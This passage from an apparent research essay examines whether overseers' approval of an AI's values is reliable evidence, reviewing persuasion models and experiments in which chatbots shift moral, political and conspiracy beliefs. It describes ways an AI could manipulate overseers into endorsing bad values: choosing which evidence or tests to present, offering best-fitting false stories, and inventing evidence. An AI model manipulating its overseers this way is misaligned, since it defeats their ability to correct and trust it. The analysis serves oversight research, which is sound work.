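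Unravelling depends on overseers knowing that the score exists and that the AI has it. A withheld safety score leaves a visible gap, but a withheld moral consideration usually doesn't, because nobody has a list of everything that bears on a value. The omissions that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test also left no visible gap.

The prosecutor would still win convictions 60% of the time if he had to disclose everything he found. Kamenica and Gentzkow also analyze a version of their game in which the sender learns the result of his investigation privately and can conceal any part of it, but whatever he reports must be verifiable. If the receiver knows which investigation he ran, the outcomes are the same as before. The sender's advantage comes from choosing what to investigate, and a duty to report the findings doesn't remove it. Similarly, requiring an AI to reveal every test result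 would do little if the AI also chose which tests to run.

### Several AIs with different aims

An overseer might do better to consult several AIs. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) gives conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. One reason is that if two senders each disclose everything, neither gains by withholding something, because the receiver still learns it from the other.

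Collina and colleagues extend this to conversations between one user, Alice, and several AIs that all have the wrong goals. They assume that some weighted combination of the AIs' goals comes close to Alice's. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each with the goal of helping patients but also a bias towards its sponsor's drugs. Every drug has one maker, so if every maker sponsors an AI, the biases cancel and the average of the AIs' goals is the doctor's goal.

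The central result assumes that some weighted average of the AIs' goals is close to Alice's, though she doesn't need to know the weights. If a perfectly aligned AI could tell Alice her best action, then in every equilibrium (every situation in which no AI gains by changing its own strategy) she does nearly as well as she would with that AI. To see why, suppose one of the AIs switched to advising her perfectly. She would act on the advice whoever gave it, so the result would be the same whichever AI switched. In equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise either. If that average is within ε of Alice's payoff, she is already within 2ε of the best she could do.

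The assumption about goals is stronger than it looks. If one AI wants only approvals and another wants only refusals, no combination of their goals favours good values over bad ones, and the result guarantees nothing. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, since in the courtroom model a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who both choose evidence end up revealing everything. For the guarantee to apply, enough of the AIs must care at least a little about good decisions, and their biases must point in different directions. If every developer trains on similar data and ratings, a bias that all their AIs share will survive any averaging.

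Collina and colleagues tested the assumption by having a language model with a hand-written prompt play the human and judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They then rephrased the prompt 100 times, with each version standing for an imperfectly aligned AI. The best weighted combination of these versions matched the "human" much better than any single one. But rephrasing one prompt scatters errors around the original, and averaging works best on errors like these. A test on real people's answers to opinion surveys, with language models as the AIs, gave a similar result. This is better evidence, although the opinions that surveys measure are very different from the values of an AI with its own stake in the outcome.

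Alice also has to be able to use what she hears. In the main version, she knows every AI's way of conversing and responds perfectly. In another version, she tries each AI and then relies on the one that led her to the best decisions. Competition to be chosen then protects her under much weaker assumptions. But she has to be able to tell which decisions were best, and an overseer who could do that for values would hardly need the AI's advice.

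### A persuader who supplies the interpretation

In all these models the receiver knows what each piece of evidence means, and the persuader only controls which pieces she gets. In moral argument, both sides often know the facts already, and the persuader offers a way of interpreting them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) models this by changing only how the receiver interprets evidence. She hears several explanations of the same facts, adopts the one under which those facts were most likely, and then reasons from it correctly.

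Their main example is an investor considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. In the example, the entrepreneur's true chance of success has been the same throughout, so the investor should put the chance that the sixth company succeeds at 57%. A persuader tells her that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, and her estimate rises to 80%. She prefers his story because it fits the record better, giving the exact sequence of results a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under the true account. If she is willing to consider any story, he can raise her estimate to 99%. An overseer is in much the same position when an AI with two early lapses and then three clean trials says that its developers fixed the fault after the second lapse.

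The persuader still faces a limit, because a story that fits the facts well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts shouldn't change anyone's beliefs much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that he can raise her belief in any possibility to at most her prior for it divided by the probability of the facts under her own explanation. If an overseer has a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, he can win approval when that probability is 60% or less. The figure is the same *p* ÷ *t* as before, but it now protects her far less, because any particular long and varied record is improbable under every honest explanation, just as any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses is. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that, with enough data open to interpretation, the persuader can produce any belief that the unambiguous data haven't ruled out.

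That is very close to premise 2, but it depends on a receiver with particular weaknesses. She will consider any story, doesn't invent her own, and doesn't discount the persuader's for his interest in the outcome. She also doesn't allow for his having chosen it after seeing the facts. This last weakness also explains why reviewers in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, who saw one analysis out of a hundred, let the reports through. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call it unrealistic to suppose that people will consider every story, and use the case to find the outer limits of persuasion. They also tried a more suspicious receiver, who holds stories from biased persuaders to a stricter standard. She could still be misled, and she responded less to all evidence, including sound evidence.

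Opposing advocates don't help this receiver as they help Alice. If one persuader wants her belief higher and another wants it lower, each can beat the other's story with one that fits better, until the winning story makes everything that happened look inevitable and she learns nothing from the events. A jury in this model reaches the verdict it would have reached before hearing any evidence that was open to interpretation. An overseer who had heard both sides would then endorse her own initial opinion, which protects her from being talked into a bad value but also preserves any mistakes she started with. The experiments on AI debate offer evidence on whether human judges are more like Alice or this receiver.

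An honest AI that kept to accurate explanations would argue at a disadvantage against a dishonest one. When an adviser who wants the investor to hold the correct belief offers her the true explanation, a rival can still push her belief to 99%. If the adviser instead offers a false explanation that leads to the same correct belief but fits the record 29 times better than the true one, the rival can push her belief only to 76%.

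Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe two investors, one who thinks 20% of funds like the one on offer are good and one who thinks 40% are. A broker can persuade each separately with a different story about the fund's past returns, but no single story persuades both. Developers could use this limitation, because reviewers who start from different views are harder to win over when they all hear one public case than when each talks privately with the AI. Their errors may still be correlated, as the previous section explained, but the AI has fewer ways to cause them.

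Finding the story that fits best takes work, which the models leave out. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computing resources, natural or artificial, needed to generate persuasive messages as a main reason why persuasion is hard. An AI could try thousands of framings on an audience, while a human advocate can try only a handful. The AI might also not need to see the evidence first. The economist Aina has studied a persuader who supplies interpretations of possible events in advance, without controlling or knowing what the receiver will observe. An AI could tell its overseers beforehand that a favourable outside review would confirm its values and that a hostile one would show that outsiders misunderstand them.

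Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume throughout that the persuader can change the receiver's prior only by interpreting evidence. They note that if he could also tell her what to believe at the outset, and she would entertain any such proposal, he could bring her to any belief he liked. This safeguard may be weak for moral questions. The persuasive but wrong argument that Dai worried about could work by changing which values seem plausible to start with, and an overseer has no record of moral base rates to check it against.

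An ideal Bayesian overseer can't be persuaded to approve almost anything, because her prior and her approval threshold limit how often any persuader can win her approval. Premise 2 therefore depends on how far real overseers fall short of this ideal by misjudging how an AI selects its evidence, mistaking the best-fitting story for the true one, or letting the AI set their starting beliefs. Measuring that shortfall requires evidence about people, which the models don't provide.

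## How far AI can move attitudes and moral judgements

The best support for premise 2, that a strong enough persuader can get overseers to endorse almost any value, would be an experiment in which AI moved similar groups of people in opposite directions on the same question. If it could move people only one way, that side might have had the better case. The question would have to be about values, since those are what overseers endorse. The shift would have to be large enough to turn refusals into approvals, since someone whose agreement rises from 10 to 20 on a 100-point scale still disagrees. It would also have to last until the overseer gives her endorsement, and longer if she keeps monitoring the AI. None of the experiments described here meets all of these conditions, though there is some evidence for each.

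### Policy attitudes

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, paid online volunteers rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then discussed it by text, for a median of 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

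The human persuaders were 132 ordinary crowd workers, 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect compared with the control group, and AI's lead over each group of persuaders, in points on the 100-point scale.

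| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching increased their effect by about one point, which could be chance. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

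The AI normally replied with about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims moved people further, largely regardless of whether the claims were true. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available, and there is little sign that it understands its listeners better than a good debater does.

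An average shift of 13 points can occur whether many or few people change sides. Among those who initially opposed the position, 48% of the people who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Some who switched probably held weak opinions near the middle of the scale. The debaters had also picked positions they thought were easy to defend, and nobody argued the other side of the same ten questions. The result shows that AI can win over many opponents of an arguable policy, but not that it could have persuaded the same people of the opposite view.

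The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people do with money. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The sacrifice was small, but a donation is harder to dismiss as evidence of persuasion than a rating on a scale.

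### Voters moved both ways

A voting experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 did test both directions. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became slightly more favourable, and people who opposed that candidate shifted towards them by a larger amount. Lin and colleagues found similar effects in national elections in Canada and Poland.

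The effect on the American race was modest. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, but few people will switch candidates because of a shift that size.

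Shifts elsewhere were larger. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries where chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more in many cases. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the *Nature* study, mentions double-digit shifts on a ballot measure. The effect on the presidential race may have been smaller because Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade and probably knew much less about the measure. If so, AI persuasion works best where people have not yet made up their minds. Reviewers may well be in that position when they meet an unfamiliar rule for an AI's conduct.

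### Moral judgements

A preference between candidates is not a moral value, and methods that change views on policy may not change moral judgements. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight ways of instructing an AI to persuade in an earlier set of experiments. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to reframe the issue in moral terms worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. When people agree on the facts but disagree about values, the AI may have fewer useful facts to offer.

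Even so, two experiments from 2026 found that chatbots can shift moral judgements. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned as a deontologist, who thinks morality means keeping to rules, and the other as a utilitarian, who thinks it means producing the best overall results. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot.

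In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a benefit greater than the harm, so the act is right under one of the two philosophies and wrong under the other. In the other half, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, and the act is wrong under both. Comparing a person's answers on the two kinds of dilemma gives separate scores for how strongly they refuse to do harm and how much weight they give to outcomes.

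Each chatbot raised the score that matched its philosophy and left the other score roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. If scores follow a normal curve, a gap of 0.90 means that about 82% of the people who talked to the deontological chatbot had a higher deontological score than the other group's average. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

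Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what premise 2 requires. Lyu and colleagues randomly divided similar people into two groups and moved them apart on a moral question, using chatbots that each argued for a standard position in ethics. Everyone in the first study talked to a chatbot, so part of the change since the first week could come from thinking about the same dilemmas twice, though that wouldn't explain the gap between the groups. A more serious weakness is that participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so two weeks later some may have been remembering the answers they had settled on, without having become more deontological in general. In addition, 34 of the original 160 people did not complete all three rounds, and if those who disliked the chatbot's reasoning were more likely to leave, the results overstate its influence.

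The second study, with 274 Americans, included a control group who judged the dilemmas alone. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations relative to that group, and the utilitarian one raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and torture of suspected terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by raising people's deontological scores, lowered their willingness to vote for each of the 11 by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

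These policy figures are indirect effects. They combine the chatbot's effect on the scores with the association between scores and policy views, and only the first was tested by randomisation. People with high deontological scores may differ from others in ways the chatbot did not cause. Policies from opposite ends of politics all lost support, which also fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation that thinking about not doing harm makes people wary of approving anything new.

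The experiment is also relevant to how developers collect approval. If a company builds principles into a chatbot and later asks its users whether they approve of those principles, the chatbot may already have moved the users' views towards them.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, and for the other four it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. The persuasive chatbot's instructions described it as an ethics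 coach with a "neutral position" and told it not to reveal which way it was pushing.

The AI argued for leniency when someone had rated an act above 5 and for strictness when the rating was below 5. Average ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. In the strict condition they rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 of the people who returned for the follow-up had been in that condition. The change in how much punishment people wanted was small and inconsistent.

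The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and chance could produce the same pattern. A very high rating often partly reflects a passing mood or a slip, so the next one tends to be closer to the person's usual view. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, high ratings would tend to fall and low ones to rise even if the chatbot did nothing. Averaging the control acts together does not rule this out, because their falls and rises cancel. The study's main index of persuasion has the same fault. It counts any movement towards the middle as positive for the persuaded acts, but for the control acts it records only whether the rating went up or down.

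Teng and colleagues address this in their supplement by splitting the control acts at the midpoint. Over the few minutes of a conversation, high ratings fell and low ones rose only for the acts people had discussed with the persuasive chatbot. That is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the lenient result only just reached significance (p = 0.045), and people who had rated an act five minutes earlier probably remembered the number. The two-week result is weaker because the high control ratings had also fallen significantly by then, which the supplement attributes to regression to the mean. The supplement compares the groups' changes from the second rating to the third but reports no such comparison from the first to the third, so it isn't clear how much of the lasting change came from the chatbot. The abstract also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but neither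 group's further change was significant.

Participants rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice its influence. That may be right, but the researchers did not ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds, and the two chatbots being rated had talked about different things.

On average, the shifts in this study did not take people across the midpoint of the scale. Those who thought an act clearly wrong still thought it wrong after hearing the case for leniency, and those who thought it fairly harmless still did after hearing the case against. This is partly because Teng and colleagues told the chatbot that the change "does not have to be too drastic". The same person could move in different directions on different acts, but no one heard both cases about the same act. An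 earlier group of volunteers had also rated the acts close to the middle of the scale, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an AI defended something that nearly everyone condemns.

### How long the shifts last

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | two weeks | all, if none of it is regression to the mean |
| Lyu and colleagues | two weeks | 72% (deontological), 81% (utilitarian) |
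| Voters, in Vargiu and Nai's account | one month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | one month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | five to ten months | 14% |

The percentages for Lyu and colleagues measure each group's change since its first test, so they would include any effect of repeating the dilemmas. The moral studies also stopped earliest, too soon to tell whether moral views keep their new position better than political ones, as the results might suggest.

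The longest follow-up was a survey that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in September 2026 without preregistering it. AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the volunteers from the charity experiment received another £1, neither AI nor human persuaders still had a measurable effect on how much they donated.

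The fading matters less for a sign-off than for continuing oversight. A developer who asks for approval at the end of a conversation gets it while the effect is strongest. After several months without further contact, most of the effect would wear off, and the overseer would decide mainly on her earlier view. But many overseers will use the AI every day. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect, a question Hackenburg and colleagues list for future work. Whether an AI meets Barnes's test of highly competent persuasion depends on the answer, because under that test the AI only has to bring the person back before the last effect wears off.

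### The sceptics' case

Several political scientists think that fears about AI persuasion go beyond the evidence. According to *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), most people will keep consuming little political news, and durably changing public opinion at scale will remain difficult. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay find that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. Simon added in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that political views are notoriously hard to shift, especially deeply held ones.

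People in the experiments were paid to sit through a conversation, and few voters will seek one out. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes a 2026 study that estimated the cost of persuading one voter by chatbot at $48 to $75, compared with about $100 by traditional methods, and identified getting people to engage as the main obstacle. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports on the 2025 experiments that long conversations full of information work best but are hard to bring about outside a study.

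This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will swing elections, but it gives overseers little reassurance, because their job is to read what the AI writes. A reviewer who spends a working day reading a model's explanations of its own answers gives them far more attention than any campaign could get from a voter.

The sceptics' point about deeply held beliefs also applies to overseers. If overseers have firm views on the values under review, the presidential race results suggest that one conversation will move them only a little. The findings may also not apply to overseers because the participants chose to take part in online studies and had no responsibility for what followed from their answers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over people held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, but they accept that people who would never volunteer for such conversations may respond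 differently. Nature Asia notes that the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI was trying to persuade them, so knowing this doesn't seem to protect people completely. Trained reviewers with time to check claims and consult colleagues might do better, but none of these experiments tested such reviewers.

There is also some evidence that returns diminish. According to a research summary from Bocconi University, small language models match people at writing single persuasive messages, even without being trained to persuade. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring messages to the reader nor making them interactive was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, also found that tailoring added little, about 0.4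 points. But they found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so a single written message is probably a poor guide to what an AI can do in dialogue.

### From present systems to stronger ones

The AI that developers most want to check may be far more capable than those in the experiments. Estimating how persuasive it would be requires extrapolating from their results, which so far suggest modest gains. Across 17 models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times as much computing power makes a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend held, moving people by 50 points instead of 10 would take about 10²⁵ times as much computing power. The relationship between computing power and persuasion was also unclear among models that commercial developers had refined with their own methods.

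Refinement after the main training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this refinement were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This added about 2.3 points to open-source models, enough for a small one to match a much larger commercial system, but only about 0.6 to the leading commercial models. Selecting replies this way is the kind of search for approval described in the second section, and it worked without anyone teaching the models to manipulate.

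The number of claims an AI can usefully make also seems limited. In the 2026 experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If each further tripling added the same, the next four points would take about 110 claims in 14 minutes, or eight a minute, which is more than most people could take in. A stronger AI would have to do something other than make more claims. It might choose better claims, control what evidence the person sees elsewhere, or earn trust over months of being useful. These experiments can't measure any of that, because they involved only one or a few conversations between strangers.

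So far, the evidence supports a much weaker version of premise 2. AI can move volunteers' stated views in either direction on contested policies and moral dilemmas, and it can win over a large minority of those who disagree with a defensible position, though most of the effect on policy views fades within a year. It is an extrapolation to claim that AI could get people to endorse a value they firmly reject, or that it could do this to experienced overseers.

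Endorsement could still lose much of its value as evidence under the weaker version. On their own, the hypothetical reviewers in the second section approve 90% of good values and 20% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Suppose an AI argues for every value and converts 48% of those who would have refused, the rate at which AI won over opponents in the policy experiments. Reviewers then approve about 95% of good values and 58% of bad ones, and the ratio falls to 1.6. Human persuaders who converted 24–34% would reduce it to between 2.0 and 2.4. An AI would have to convert about nine in ten to reduce it to 1.06, the ratio with the strong persuader in the original example.

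At a ratio of 1.6, three reviewers with independent errors would together still provide nearly as much evidence as one unpersuaded reviewer, but if all three have heard the same AI, their errors may not be independent.

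## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

The last calculation assumed that an AI wins over 48% of would-be refusers whether the values it argues for are good or bad. That may be too pessimistic. If it won over only 24% when arguing for bad values, and still 48% when arguing for good ones, reviewers would approve 39% of bad values instead of 58%, and the likelihood ratio of their approval would be 2.4 instead of 1.6. The truth advantage is how much further the same persuader moves people towards true claims than towards false ones. If it is large, endorsement remains useful evidence even when a strong persuader argues for everything.

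### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, supplied the usual terms, symmetric and asymmetric weapons, in his 2017 essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*. A symmetric weapon works equally well for whoever uses it. Violence is symmetric because the side that wins a fight may not be the side that is right, and Alexander said the same of rhetoric. He called logical debate asymmetric because, among charitable and intelligent people, the side that is right can offer better evidence and more compelling moral principles. He acknowledged that these conditions may never occur in real life.

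Overseers need their conversations with an AI to favour true claims over false ones. Armstrong worries that an AI could get the results of brainwashing from a calm and rational chat. If so, a chat stops favouring true claims once one side is skilful enough.

There are good reasons to expect true claims to persuade somewhat better than false ones. They usually have more evidence behind them and are less likely to contradict what the listener already knows. People also seem to respond to evidence when an AI gives it to them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 US adults to find out why talking to an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect changed little when they told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the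 length of the AI's replies. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

Listeners respond to what looks like evidence, and a persuader who is free to invent it can always produce more. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, a false story chosen to fit the known facts can be more persuasive than the true one. An AI may also be better than people at arguing for things that are wrong. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen point out that people who defend weak or immoral positions face social, emotional and reputational harm, and that language models don't. Developers can also reward a model directly for changing people's minds. Jones and Bergen compare this to training an AI to play Go better than its makers can, and suggest that such a model might get past people's ordinary caution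 in ways its makers don't understand.

### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this question in four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. An AI, randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, then talked with each participant, typically for five to ten minutes, and the participant rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true, so the AI that argued against them was nearly always arguing for the truth.

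The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief started at 55 on average. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it, and the difference between those two shifts could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, and belief fell by 12.9 points or rose by 11.9. The ordinary model's safeguards made little difference, because it followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. On average, then, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it.

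In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The AI could persuade many people that a false theory might have some truth to it, but it seldom made them sure. Costello and colleagues had not planned this comparison, though the fourth experiment showed the same pattern. This pattern would favour overseers with a high threshold for approval, since a reviewer who starts at 55 and approves only at 90 has to move 35 points.

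In the first experiment, participants who heard the AI argue for their theory were no more suspicious of it than the others. They rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer, their trust in AI rose slightly more, and they thought it no more biased. They also found it less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued for the theory was agreeing with them. Overseers who start out sympathetic to a bad proposal may likewise feel that the AI arguing for it is on their side.

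The effects on what people said they would do in public were less symmetric. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and estimated how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. The case for the theory raised public support by nine points at most, even with models that moved private belief just as far. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they pass on than about what they believe. Reviewers also have to answer for what they sign off on, so similar caution might restrain them. But the participants probably knew that conspiracy theories have a bad reputation, and a reviewer is unlikely to feel the same embarrassment about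 a reasonable-sounding rule for an AI's conduct.

### Listeners who resist and persuaders who hold back

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief in the theories by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but when it argued for them, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9. The fact-check rated 6% of its claims for the theories false, down from 23%. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately and call its results exploratory.

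The drop had two causes. The AI failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the other conversations, its arguments kept 64% of their earlier effect, or between seven and eight points. So weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the loss, and the AI's failure to argue its side accounts for the rest.

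If true claims persuade better because listeners can recognise weak arguments, that ability helps them against any persuader. If the advantage exists because the persuader won't argue for falsehoods, overseers are relying on *h*, the probability that the AI would hold back if the values were bad, and they need independent grounds for believing that *h* is high.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 promoted the theories in only 21% of the conversations where it was meant to and argued against them in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88–97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Claude raised it most, although it had the lowest rate of false claims of the three, at 41% compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Three models are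 too few to establish a pattern, but in this experiment lying more did not guarantee persuading more.

Making an AI more persuasive can also make it less truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) made models up to 51% more persuasive through extra training and up to 27% more persuasive through instructions. They checked 466,769 claims from the models' political conversations and found that where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also lowered accuracy. This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. The methods worked by getting models to supply more information, and a model that makes more claims may get more of them wrong. Still, a developer who rewarded an AI for overseers' approval without checking its claims could unintentionally cause the same decline in accuracy.

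Costello and colleagues also tested whether they could undo the harm. They told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against their theory received a similar correction, which preserved the effect of the first conversation. The correction therefore didn't simply reverse what the first conversation had done.

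These corrections had advantages that an overseer would seldom have. They came within minutes, from a model that could read the whole conversation and the persuader's instructions, and the researchers had already told participants to expect falsehoods. In real use, an overseer would first have to find out that the AI had misled someone.

### Questions with a right answer

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions, which make it easier to tell who was right. They rewarded quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for persuading them. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. On each question, the quiz taker's partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. A control group took the quiz alone.

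In the table, choosing an answer counts as endorsing it. The likelihood ratio is the share of quiz takers who chose the right answer when their partner argued for it, divided by the share who chose the wrong answer when their partner argued for that one.

| Quiz takers | Chose the right answer | Chose the wrong answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70% | 30% | 2.4 |
| With a paid human persuader | 78% | 38% | 2.1 |
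| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 45% | 1.8 |

Claude was nearly twice as effective when it argued for right answers as when it argued for wrong ones, relative to the number of answers it could have changed. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right, so Claude had many more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct. On balance, it corrected about 41% of the errors when it argued for right answers and overturned about 22% of the right answers when it argued for wrong ones. It had no such advantage in the number of answers it changed, since it raised accuracy by 12.2 points in the first case and lowered it by 15.1 in the second.

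Even so, people's answers after hearing Claude were weaker evidence than their answers alone. (Another tally in the same paper, based on how often people gave the answer their partner wanted, puts the ratio at 1.9 with Claude and 2.4 with human persuaders.) A truth advantage of this size slows the loss of information when a persuader argues for everything, but doesn't prevent it.

People might learn to discount a persuader who is often wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the third experiment, the AI adviser argued for the right answer on the first four questions with some participants and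 for the wrong answer on all four with others. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the AI talked people out of their correct answer.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers revealed the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
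| Researchers revealed nothing | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people followed an AI that had been wrong every time at least as readily as one that had been right every time (48% versus 38%, a gap that could be chance). With feedback, they learned to resist the unreliable AI, but they also came to trust the reliable one so much that two in three gave up a correct answer when it misled them.

Overseers are closer to the people who had no feedback, because nobody can reveal the right answer after each discussion of an AI's values. The row for people who had feedback is relevant to whether overseers should trust an AI about values because of its record on questions with checkable answers. The AI still misled people after building a good record, and that record made them easier to mislead.

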